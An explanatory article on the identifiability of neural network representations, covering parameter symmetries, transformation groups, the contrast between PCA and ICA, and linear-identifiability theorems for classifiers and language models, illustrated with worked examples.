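# Statistical and structural identifiability of learned representations

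## What is a learned representation, and what would it mean for it to be identifiable?

The identifiability of a learned representation is the extent to which the training data and the training objective determine what a neural network computes internally. The idea comes from statistics, where it applies to the unknown quantities in a model. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates it with a biased coin. Unlimited tosses would determine the coin's probability of heads exactly, so that probability is identifiable. The tosses could instead come from a computer program that draws a number from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is zero or above. The frequency of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation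 of 2 gives the same frequency as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so even unlimited tosses cannot determine μ and σ separately.

The program has two hidden quantities, but a neural network has millions or billions, so this kind of ambiguity can arise in far more ways.

### Encoders, losses and runs

A network computes its output in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list and passes it on. The list that a chosen layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input, and the function from the input to that list is the encoder. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$, with one function per layer. The encoder for layer $l$ is the part of this chain up to and including $f^{(l)}$. Each number in the list is one coordinate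 of the representation, usually the activity of one artificial neuron.

The adjustable numbers inside the layers are called weights. The course notes in MIT's *Representation Learning* distinguish the weights, which training produces, from the representation, which is the output when those weights are applied to a particular input.

Suppose every image in a collection is black with one white square, always at the same height. The images differ only in the square's horizontal position and its size, measured as half its side length. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) analyse images of this kind in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Each image may have thousands of pixels, but an encoder could in principle compress it to two numbers without losing any information. Real encoders do something similar with messier data. For example, MIT's *Representation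 Learning (Autoencoders)* shows handwritten digits compressed to two numbers each, with images of the same digit landing close together.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. In an autoencoder, a common design, the encoder is followed by a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from the short list, and the loss can be the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The expected loss is the average loss over the whole distribution of data. A minimiser is any setting of the weights that makes the expected loss as small as the model allows. Most identifiability theory is about minimisers, which is an idealisation, because real training uses a finite number of examples and usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

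Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values, and the examples typically arrive in random order. A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator behind these choices. A run is one training of a fixed model, with a fixed loss and data distribution, from its own seed. Runs of large models are expensive, so most models have only one. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, a family of openly released language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

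### Why the weights are never unique

Two runs almost never end with the same weights, and it would be a mistake to read much into that. Take a network with a single hidden layer. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write its output as a sum over the hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

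Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights going into neuron $j$, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $a_j$ holds the weights going out. Swapping neurons 1 and 2, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output is the same for every input. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

Reordering is the simplest case, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), catalogues many others. With the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. With tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, one can flip the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights. If there is no nonlinearity between two layers, one can apply any invertible matrix to the first layer and its inverse to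 the second. Like reordering, these changes leave the loss the same, so if one setting of the weights minimises the loss, all its variants do too. The data therefore don't determine the weights.

The better question is whether the data determine the encoder, meaning the function from inputs to representations. This only partly solves the problem, because swapping two hidden neurons also swaps two coordinates of the hidden layer's representation, and doubling a neuron's incoming weights stretches one of them. Any sensible definition of "the same representation" has to allow some differences of this sort.

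Some differences between representations are harder to treat as trivial. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged but gives the representation an extra coordinate, which can hold almost anything. Theiss and colleagues studied small networks that compute "exclusive or" (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They found that enlarged networks with exactly the same function could represent inputs so differently that inputs that looked alike in one hidden layer looked different in another, and the two patterns of similarity were nearly uncorrelated. A network's input-output behaviour therefore does not by itself determine its hidden representation, though they also prove that under certain conditions choosing the solution with the smallest weights makes the pattern of similarity unique again.

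### Which differences to forgive

The differences one agrees to overlook are called the allowed transformations. They form a group in the mathematical sense, meaning that each has an inverse and applying two in a row gives another allowed transformation. Three groups matter most, and the white squares illustrate how they differ. Suppose an encoder gives position as its first coordinate and size as its second, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The four images with extreme values of both position and size then sit at the corners of a square in the plane. The table lists where these corners move under a stretch and shear, under a rotation, and under a swap of the axes with one of them flipped.

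| Image | Original | Stretched and sheared | Rotated | Swapped and flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, left | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| small, right | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, −1) |
| large, right | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) | (1, −1) |
| large, left | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

The stretch and shear is an example of an invertible linear map. It turns the square into a slanted parallelogram and changes the distances between points. Both diagonals of the square were 1.41 long, but now one is 3.16 and the other is still 1.41. The map preserves linear decodability, which means that a property can be read off as a weighted sum of the coordinates. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first and halving the result recovers the position exactly. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams,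 2024) explains that people care about linear decodability because the next layer can readily access whatever a linear decoder can read from a layer.

A rotation is a rigid motion, as are reflections and shifts. It keeps all distances the same, and linear decoding still works. But the first coordinate is now 0.8 times the position minus 0.6 times the size, so it mixes the two.

Swapping and flipping the axes is a signed permutation. Even the individual coordinates keep their meaning. One is still size and the other is still position, but their order has changed and position now runs from right to left. Nelson and colleagues point out that there is no reasonable way to remove this remaining ambiguity, because left-to-right is no more correct than right-to-left.

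Every signed permutation is a rigid motion, and every rigid motion is a linear map when the representations have mean zero. So of the three claims, "the same up to signed permutation" is the strongest and "the same up to a linear map" is the weakest.

Researchers disagree about which group of transformations to ignore when comparing representations. One argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. If the representation is multiplied by a matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the network works as before. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) accepts this but argues that ignoring all such maps ignores too much. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, and in the paper's experiments, networks trained from different random starting weights had similar distances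 between examples, a similarity that a comparison up to linear maps ignores. The paper also proves that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, an invertible linear map can turn almost any representation of those examples into almost any other, so agreement up to such a map is uninformative. This last objection matters when agreement is measured on a finite sample, but has less force against theorems about the whole data distribution.

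Rotations are not always harmless either. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", and rotating those would destroy what makes them useful. To test whether individual axes also matter in ordinary language models, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the small Pythia-160M with other language models and with a second copy from a different seed. They paired each neuron in one model with its most correlated neuron in the other, then checked the pairs on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27. It fell to 0.25 after a random rotation of the axes, which leaves every distance intact. The drop is tiny, but it appeared in all twelve pairs of models, so individual coordinates do seem to carry a little information that the distances don't.

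### The factors behind the data

In the white-squares example, a network can also be compared with the two numbers that produced each image, the square's position and size. These are the ground-truth factors, the unobserved variables from which the data arose. The data-generating process consists of the distribution of these factors (how often each position and size occurs) and the map that turns a position and a size into pixels. When a drawing program made the images, a researcher can look all this up. For photographs, text, or microscope images of cells, a researcher has to assume that such factors exist and guess what they are like.

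Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older technique for finding hidden variables that comes up often in this field. It finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated. Rescaling each coordinate to have variance 1, a step called whitening, makes the cloud equally wide in all directions. This undoes stretching and shearing but not rotation, because a cloud that is equally wide in all directions stays that way however one turns it.

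Independent component analysis (ICA) can determine the rotation, but it needs stronger assumptions. It treats the data as a linear mixture of hidden variables that are statistically independent and not Gaussian. Suppose that position and size are independent and that all values within their ranges are equally common. The cloud of points then fills a square evenly. If the square is sheared, whitening restores it, though probably tilted. ICA then turns it upright by finding the directions in which the distribution of points is least like a bell curve. Along an edge of the square, the distribution is flat. Along a diagonal, it peaks in the middle, because the diagonal adds two independent variables, and sums of independent variables tend towards a bell curve (the central limit theorem). If the factors are Gaussian, ICA can't determine the rotation, because the whitened cloud is round and looks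 the same from every angle.

Even when ICA works, it leaves the order, sign and scale of the components undetermined, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note. Fixing the variances at 1 settles the scale by convention, leaving only the order and sign undetermined (a signed permutation). This form of ICA also handles only linear mixtures, and pixels are not a linear mixture of a square's position and size. Nelson and colleagues therefore apply whitening and ICA to the encoder's output instead of the raw image, hoping that the encoder has already dealt with the nonlinear part.

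### Two questions

Nelson and colleagues named two properties that the encoder for the white squares might have. Statistical identifiability means that training the encoder again from a different seed would give the same representation, up to the allowed transformations. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the position and size of the square, again up to the allowed transformations. Only structural identifiability involves ground-truth factors, so one can study agreement between runs without knowing how the data were generated.

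The answers can differ, and they depend on the group. Suppose that ten runs all produce the same two numbers for every image, the positions of the square's left and right edges. The square's position is the average of these numbers and its size (the side length) is their difference, so a linear map recovers both factors exactly. The runs have not found the factors up to signed permutation, because neither number is the position or the size. If the runs had instead agreed perfectly on the square's position and area, even a linear map would not recover both factors, because the area grows with the square of the side length.

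## How are statistical and structural identifiability defined, and does either imply the other?

Nelson and colleagues give the two properties nearly identical formal definitions. Statistical identifiability compares the optimally trained encoders with one another, while structural identifiability compares them with the ground-truth factors. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because encoders that all match the factors also match one another. The reverse doesn't follow, because the encoders can match one another without matching the factors.

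### The definitions

Both definitions start from a data distribution $P(x)$ and a model. Let θ be one setting of the model's weights, Θ the set of all possible settings, and $L_\theta(x)$ the loss on example $x$. Each θ gives an encoder $f_\theta$ with $D$ coordinates. The set of minimisers is

$$S = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[L_\theta(x)]$$

One also has to choose a group $H$ of allowed transformations and a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$. The representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to $H$ if, for every two minimisers θ and θ′ in $S$, there is a transformation $h$ in $H$ with

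$$\| f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \| \le \varepsilon$$

where $h \circ f_{\theta'}$ means encoding first and then transforming.

The structural definition adds a distribution $P(u)$ of unobserved factors, where $u$ is also a list of $D$ numbers, and a distribution $P(x \mid u)$ of the observations that given factors produce. Together these must yield the data distribution $P(x)$. For each observation, $u(x)$ is the value of the factors that makes $x$ most likely. The model ε-nearly identifies $u$ up to $H$ if, for every minimiser θ in $S$, there is an $h$ in $H$ with

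$$\| h \circ f_\theta - u \| \le \varepsilon$$

When ε is zero, "nearly" drops out of both names.

Only the structural definition refers to anything outside the model and its data. Researchers can therefore test statistical identifiability, at least approximately, by retraining the model, but they can't test structural identifiability directly unless they know $u$.

Both definitions consider only minimisers, which is an idealisation. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise identifiability theory for this because the theory can't explain the effects of starting weights or of how training unfolds. The definitions also cover every minimiser, however unlikely training is to find it. A model could therefore fail both definitions even though all its actual runs agree, because gradient descent keeps ending up in the same part of $S$.

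The transformation $h$ may depend on the pair of runs, but it must be the same for all inputs. Otherwise one could pick a separate shift for each image, and any two encoders would count as the same.

The error, written with double bars, is the largest ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers over all inputs, ignoring any set of inputs that has probability zero (the essential supremum). If two encoders agree perfectly on 99.9% of images and differ by 5 on the rest, the error is 5, although the average difference is only 0.005. Nelson and colleagues report average distances in their experiments, so those figures aren't values of ε. Multiplying every output by ten also multiplies the error by ten, so they divide the average by the largest distance between any two representations.

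If there is no noise and different factors always give different images, the target $u(x)$ is the factors that produced the image, such as the white square's position and size. With noise, Hyvärinen and colleagues concede that it is "not quite clear" how to define identifiability for hidden variables, because even someone who knew exactly how a process mixes them couldn't undo the noise. Nelson and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by using the factors' most likely value as the target. Suppose an observation is a single factor plus bell-curve noise. The most likely value of the factor is then the observation itself, so an encoder that copies its input satisfies the definition exactly, even though its output differs from the actual factor by the amount of the noise.

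The researcher also has to decide which numbers describe the factors. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of colour, which can be written as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness. Both produce the same images, but the conversion between them isn't linear, so an encoder that recovers one up to a linear map doesn't recover the other up to a linear map.

### Why recovery implies agreement

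Suppose that every minimiser recovers the factors $u$ up to $H$ with an error of at most δ. Then for any two minimisers, θ and θ′, there are transformations $h$ and $h'$ in $H$ that bring their respective representations within δ of $u$. To get from the second representation to the first, we can apply $h'$, which brings it close to $u$, and then undo $h$. The combined transformation $h^* = h^{-1} \circ h'$ is in $H$, because a group contains the inverses and combinations of its members.

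Let $C$ be the most that any member of $H$ can stretch a distance. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\| f_\theta - h^* \circ f_{\theta'} \|
&= \| h^{-1} \circ h \circ f_\theta - h^{-1} \circ h' \circ f_{\theta'} \| \\
&\le C\, \| h \circ f_\theta - h' \circ f_{\theta'} \| \\
&\le C \left( \| h \circ f_\theta - u \| + \| u - h' \circ f_{\theta'} \| \right) \\
&\le 2C\delta
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line is the triangle inequality, since going from one run to the other through $u$ can't be shorter than going directly. So the runs agree up to $H$ with an error of at most $2C\delta$. Nelson and colleagues point out that the argument works for the average error as well as the largest error.

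Rigid motions and signed permutations preserve distances, so for them $C = 1$ and the bound is $2\delta$. No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a factor ranges from 0 to 10 and only its sign is undetermined. If one run's estimates are always 0.1 too high and another's are always 0.1 too low, each run is within $\delta = 0.1$ of the truth, but the two are $2\delta = 0.2$ apart.

No finite $C$ exists for the group of all invertible linear maps, because the group includes multiplication by arbitrarily large numbers. This does no harm if recovery is exact (δ = 0), because the two transformed representations are then equal and undoing $h$ can't create a difference. But if there is any error, undoing $h$ can magnify it without limit. Suppose a factor lies between 0 and 1. One run outputs the factor exactly, and another outputs 1,000 times an estimate that is off by up to 0.01. Both recover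 the factor to within 0.01 up to scaling, but when the first run's output is rescaled to match the second's, the two can differ by about 10.

Allowing only linear maps that stretch distances at most tenfold, for example, doesn't fix this, because those maps don't form a group. Applying a tenfold stretch twice gives a hundredfold one. Nelson and colleagues accept that their theorem is probably of little use for linear maps and suggest proving agreement directly in that case.

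### What disagreement rules out

The theorem is perhaps most useful in reverse. If two minimisers still differ by an error of $e$ after the best allowed transformation, at least one of them misses the factors by $e/2C$ or more. For rigid motions, a gap of 0.4 between runs means that at least one run is off by at least 0.2. This holds for any factors, so one can rule out recovery without knowing what the factors are.

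This applies to the extra neuron that the later layers ignore. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) studies this construction in networks that predict labels. One minimiser could use the extra coordinate to store the brightness of the image, and another could use it to store the amount of noise in the background. If neither quantity is a linear function of the other run's coordinates, no linear map turns one representation into the other. Exact statistical identifiability therefore fails even up to linear maps, and so does exact recovery of any $D$ factors, although the remaining coordinates might still be the same in every run. Sevetlidis concludes that claims about what a representation keeps or discards need some support beyond the network's predictions, such as a narrow layer with no spare coordinates or an extra term in the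 loss.

This kind of argument has two limits. First, disagreement is evidence only against recovery up to the group used in the comparison. The weak correlations that de Varda and colleagues found between paired neurons make it unlikely that both language models represent the same factors with one factor per neuron, but both could still represent the same factors up to a linear map. Second, the theorem applies only to minimisers, so two real runs may disagree because one of them stopped too early.

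### Agreement on the wrong curve

The simplest example of agreement without recovery needs no neural network. Suppose that $y = x^2$, that $x$ takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, and that the model is a straight line, $f(x) = ax + b$, with squared error as its loss. Treat the height of the line as a representation with one coordinate and $x^2$ as the target. The expected loss works out as

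$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x^2 - ax - b)^2\right] = \frac{1}{180} + \frac{(a-1)^2}{12} + \left(b + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{a-1}{2}\right)^2$$

Both squared terms are zero only when the slope $a$ is 1 and the intercept $b$ is −1/6. Every run that reaches the minimum therefore gives the line $x - 1/6$, whatever its seed. The model is statistically identifiable with ε = 0, even when no transformations are allowed.

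But the line is wrong almost everywhere. Its value is −1/6 instead of 0 at $x = 0$, and 5/6 instead of 1 at $x = 1$. The largest error is 1/6, and neither more data nor more runs will reduce it. Allowing transformations helps only a little, since raising the line by 1/24 reduces the largest error to 1/8, and no straight line does better than that.

Nelson and colleagues discuss the general case of fitting a linear model to data from a noisy nonlinear process. They add that the runs do structurally identify the linear function nearest to the true one. One could object that, by that standard, any stable output identifies itself.

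### Agreement on the wrong axes

In the line example, the model couldn't represent the right answer, since a straight line can't bend. Even when a model can represent the right answer, training can produce a different one because it has a lower loss.

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate ICA with two independent sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3. This range gives them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Call them $u_1$ and $u_2$, and suppose that one can observe only the mixtures

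$$x_1 = 2u_1 + u_2, \qquad x_2 = u_2$$

The variance of $x_1$ is 4 + 1 = 5, the variance of $x_2$ is 1, and their covariance is 1. Arranged as a matrix, these numbers are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues $3 \pm \sqrt{5}$, or about 5.24 and 0.76. The eigenvalues are the variances along the two axes that PCA finds, and the axes are the matrix's eigenvectors. Because the eigenvalues differ, the axes are unique except for their signs. Every run of PCA on this distribution therefore returns the same two components, up to sign. After whitening, they are approximately

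$$z_1 = 0.85\,u_1 + 0.53\,u_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.53\,u_1 + 0.85\,u_2$$

Since all the variances are 1, these coefficients are also correlations. Each component has a correlation of 0.85 with one source and 0.53 in absolute value with the other. PCA therefore recovers neither source, though it returns the same mixtures of them every time.

The true sources $u_1$ and $u_2$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so they are one of the many whitened pairs of coordinates obtained by rotating $z_1$ and $z_2$. PCA selects $z_1$ and $z_2$ instead because, among all these pairs, theirs is the one whose first coordinate alone best rebuilds the data. The total variance of the data is 6. Rebuilding the data from $z_1$ alone leaves an expected squared error of 0.76, compared with 2 for $u_1$ and 4 for $u_2$.

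ICA judges the same rotations by how far each coordinate's distribution is from a bell curve. One measure of this is kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of $y^4$ minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that the kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and that multiplying a variable by α multiplies its kurtosis by $\alpha^4$. For a coordinate at an angle φ to the first source, this gives

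$$\mathrm{kurt}(\cos\varphi\; u_1 + \sin\varphi\; u_2) = -1.2\,(\cos^4\varphi + \sin^4\varphi)$$

For the PCA components, the result is −0.72. The value furthest from zero, −1.2, occurs only when φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, where the coordinate is $\pm u_1$ or $\pm u_2$. So ICA recovers the sources, apart from their order and signs.

Kurtosis is an imperfect measure because a few distributions that aren't bell curves also have a kurtosis of zero. *Contrast-Free ICA and Causal Inference via Wasserstein Distances to the Gaussian* (2026) instead measures the distance between each coordinate's whole distribution and a bell curve.

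In practice, ICA can look less reliable than PCA. *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets*, a review of ICA in cancer research, notes that PCA has a unique optimum, while the solutions of ICA algorithms depend on where they start. Someone choosing between the methods by repeatability alone could well pick PCA, even though it gives the wrong answer here.

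Now suppose that the sources are Gaussian, with the same means and variances. Rotating them then leaves their joint distribution unchanged (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*), so different runs of ICA can return different rotations. This problem doesn't arise if only one source is Gaussian. PCA uses only the variances and covariances, which haven't changed, so it returns the same axes as before, with the same correlations of 0.85 and 0.53. We therefore can't infer from PCA's stability whether the sources can be recovered from these data.

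### How the answer depends on the group

Whether PCA has failed here depends on which transformations we allow. The whitened components are the sources rotated by about 32 degrees, so whitened PCA recovers the sources exactly if we allow rotations, but misses them by up to 1.34 if we allow only signed permutations. That error is large, since each source ranges only from −1.73 to 1.73.

| Method and sources | Do runs agree up to signed permutation? | Are the sources recovered up to rotation? | Are the sources recovered up to signed permutation? |
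|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened PCA, uniform sources | yes | yes | no |
| ICA, uniform sources | yes | yes | yes |
| Whitened PCA, Gaussian sources | yes | yes | no |
| ICA, Gaussian sources | no | yes | no |

If all invertible linear maps are allowed, recovering the sources from a linear mixture requires neither PCA nor ICA. The raw mixtures $x_1$ and $x_2$ are already an invertible linear map of the sources, so an encoder that copies its input counts as recovering them. Recovery up to a linear map can be a considerable achievement when the inputs are pixels, because the encoder then has to undo a nonlinear process.

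The same distinction matters for current neural networks. *DSReg* (2026) deals with joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of a related one, without reconstructing the observation itself. It cites a theorem by Klindt and colleagues showing that one such method, LeJEPA, recovers the underlying factors up to a rotation when they are independent and Gaussian and all drift randomly at the same rate. The rotation remains for much the same reason as in ICA, because rotating all the factors together, before and after the drift, leaves their distribution unchanged. *DSReg* aims for the stronger kind of recovery, in which each factor has its own coordinate.

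### When agreement is enough

In both counterexamples, no minimiser was right. The curve was not among the straight lines, and the sources were not the whitened pair with the lowest PCA loss. This turns out to be the only thing that can go wrong. Suppose that the runs agree up to $H$ with an error of at most ε and that at least one minimiser, $\theta^*$, has exactly the right representation, $f_{\theta^*} = u$. Then for every other minimiser θ there is an $h$ in $H$ with

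$$\| u - h \circ f_\theta \| = \| f_{\theta^*} - h \circ f_\theta \| \le \varepsilon$$

which is structural identifiability. One correct minimiser is enough to make all of them correct, even if nobody knows which one it is.

Classical statistics often makes assumptions that guarantee this correct minimiser. In the textbook definition, which Hyvärinen and colleagues also use, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of data. Suppose a model is well specified, meaning that one of its parameter values generated the data, and we fit it by maximum likelihood. With unlimited data, the best-fitting parameters are those that reproduce the data distribution, including the true value. If the model is also identifiable, the true value is the only best fit, so separate fits agree with each other and are correct.

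Nelson and colleagues trace structural identifiability to a 1950 econometrics paper by Koopmans and Reiersøl, who asked whether only one structure in a model could have generated the observed distribution. That question also assumes that the true structure is in the model. Linear ICA similarly assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources. If they are not, there may be no set of independent components for all the runs to recover. Nelson and colleagues know of few or no theorems that establish statistical identifiability for linear ICA without also establishing structural identifiability, and they suggest that this is partly why people in that field have used the two ideas interchangeably.

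## Why do the final layers of classifiers and language models agree across runs, and when do they not?

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two classifiers or language models give the same probabilities for every input, the representations in their final hidden layers are the same up to an invertible linear map. This theorem establishes agreement between runs without assuming anything about ground-truth factors, and linear ICA mostly lacks a theorem of this kind. However, the probabilities must be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have almost identical probabilities and still have representations that no linear map connects.

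### From a representation to probabilities

The final hidden layer is the last one before the output. To make a prediction from it, the model has an output vector for each label, which is a list of numbers as long as the representation. Multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products (the dot product) gives the label's score. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. If $f(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ and $g(y)$ is the output vector of label $y$, the probability of $y$ is

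$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

In an image classifier, the labels are the classes. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, and the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. Roeder and colleagues show that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form. Contrastive predictive coding also has this form. It learns from images by picking out the patch that belongs with a given patch.

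### Why equal probabilities force a linear relation

Choose any label $y_0$ as a reference. Dividing the probability of $y$ by the probability of $y_0$ cancels the denominators, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

The left side is the log-odds of $y$ against $y_0$. The bracketed vector on the right is the displaced output vector of $y$, which is the output vector of $y$ minus that of the reference $y_0$.

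Now take a second model, with encoder $f'$ and output vectors $g'$, that gives the same probabilities. Its log-odds are the same too, so

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big)$$

This is one equation, and $f(x)$ has $D$ coordinates, so we need $D$ equations. We get them by using $D$ different labels besides the reference. Let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the first model's $D$ displaced output vectors, and $G'$ the same matrix for the second model. Then

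$$G^\top f(x) = G'^\top f'(x)$$

If $G$ is invertible, we can solve for the first representation:

$$f(x) = (G^\top)^{-1} G'^\top f'(x) = A f'(x)$$

The matrix $A$ contains only output vectors, so it is the same for every input. If $G'$ is also invertible, then so is $A$, and the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

For example, suppose the final layer has two coordinates, the labels are "cat", "dog" and "ship", and "ship" is the reference. In the first run, the displaced output vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". In the second run they are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Both runs give a certain image log-odds of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The first run's representation must then be (3, 1). In the second run, twice the first coordinate is 3 and the two coordinates add up to 1, so the representation is (1.5, −0.5). For this image and every other,

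$$f_1 = 2f'_1, \qquad f_2 = f'_1 + f'_2$$

The example also shows why the theorem holds. Once we know the output vectors, we can calculate the whole representation from the model's log-odds. The final layers of the two runs agree because each is a linear function of the same log-odds.

### Why there must be more labels than coordinates

The proof needs $G$ to be invertible, so no displaced output vector can be a weighted sum of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. Because one label serves as the reference, a model with $D$ coordinates needs at least $D + 1$ labels. (Nelson and colleagues put the minimum at $D$, but $D$ labels give only $D - 1$ displaced vectors.) If we removed "dog" from the example, the first run's log-odds would still fix its first coordinate at 3, but the second coordinate could be anything.

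Roeder and colleagues assume that both models meet the condition. Nielsen and colleagues show that only one model needs to meet it, provided that its representations also vary in all $D$ directions.

Language models usually have plenty of labels. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768 coordinates. Roeder and colleagues argue that the output vectors are then very unlikely to be linearly dependent, because they start from random values. Image classifiers often have too few labels. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the photo dataset CIFAR-10, because the dataset has only ten classes and the network's final hidden layer has 512 coordinates.

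*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out what remains true in such cases. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the representations in the example, and all three output vectors have the same value there. The new coordinate changes all the scores by the same amount, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Much like the spare neuron in Sevetlidis's construction, training can give it any value.

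The general theorem separates the part of the representation that affects the probabilities from the part that doesn't. The number of dimensions in the first part is the model's effective complexity. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when they have the same effective complexity, an invertible linear map connects the parts that affect the probabilities, and a matching map connects their output vectors. The rest of the representation can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. With ten classes there are only nine displaced output vectors, so at most nine of the ResNet's 512 dimensions are determined, even up to a linear map.

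This version also covers models of different widths, which the original theorem does not. A model with 768 coordinates and one with 1,600 can give the same probabilities, and when they do, the parts of their representations that affect those probabilities have equal dimension. The models must share a vocabulary, though Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the shared tokens of models with different vocabularies.

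### From equal probabilities to equal minimisers

Both theorems assume two models with the same probabilities, whereas statistical identifiability is about two models that minimise the same loss. The usual loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over inputs and their correct labels. If the model is well specified, all minimisers of this loss give the true probabilities, and therefore the same ones.

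Real language models probably can't represent the true probabilities. Marconato and colleagues point out that a fixed number of coordinates limits which distributions a model can express. Softmax also gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, though some never occur.

Nelson and colleagues therefore replace this assumption with a weaker one. They measure the distance from the true probabilities to the model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $p'$ this is

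$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over the inputs, and it is zero only if the two are the same. For each input, they require a unique closest distribution of the softmax form, and they require that some setting of the weights produces it for all inputs at once. The minimisers then share these closest distributions, even if the distributions are wrong. It is the same situation as with the straight line fitted to a curve.

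However, their condition takes the output vectors as given, when these are also learned in training. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of image. Each kind has its own label with probability 0.8 and each of the other two labels with probability 0.1. If the final layer has only one coordinate, the output vectors are three points on a line. The only arrangement on a line that treats the three labels alike gives them all the same probability, which isn't optimal. So in any optimal arrangement, exchanging two of the labels along with their images leaves the loss the same, but at least one such exchange gives a representation that is not a multiple of the old one.

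Statistical identifiability fails here even up to linear maps, although each useful choice of output vectors has a unique closest distribution. Ruling out this failure requires assuming that all the best choices of output vectors give the same probabilities. This assumption seems more plausible when the final layer has many coordinates than when training has to fit many labels into a few.

### What a linear relation leaves open

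Even when the theorem applies, a single coordinate of the representation has no fixed meaning, because the output vectors can undo any invertible linear map of the representation. A coordinate that tracks one property in one run can therefore mix many properties in another.

Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have a given linear decodability property or none of them do. One such property is that a weighted sum of a text's representation predicts the answer the model would give if the question "Is the text written in English?" followed the text. The main condition is that the property depends only on the part of the representation that affects the probabilities.

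The guarantee for parallel directions is a little weaker. In some language models, the step from the vector for "easy" to the one for "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". For another model with the same probabilities, Marconato and colleagues can guarantee only that the steps are parallel within the part of the space that affects those probabilities.

The theorem also doesn't connect the representation to ground-truth factors, although training with cross-entropy can recover them under extra assumptions about how the labels depend on the factors. Suppose we train a classifier on the images of white squares, with labels that depend only on the square's size. The true log-odds then depend only on size. If the model learns them exactly and meets the diversity condition, its final layer also depends only on size, so although every run would agree, none would represent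 the square's position.

### Agreement in trained models

Roeder and colleagues also tested how close trained models' representations come to being linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of weighted sums of coordinates, one from each representation, that correlate most strongly, then finds further such pairs. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the representations and 0 if they are linearly unrelated.

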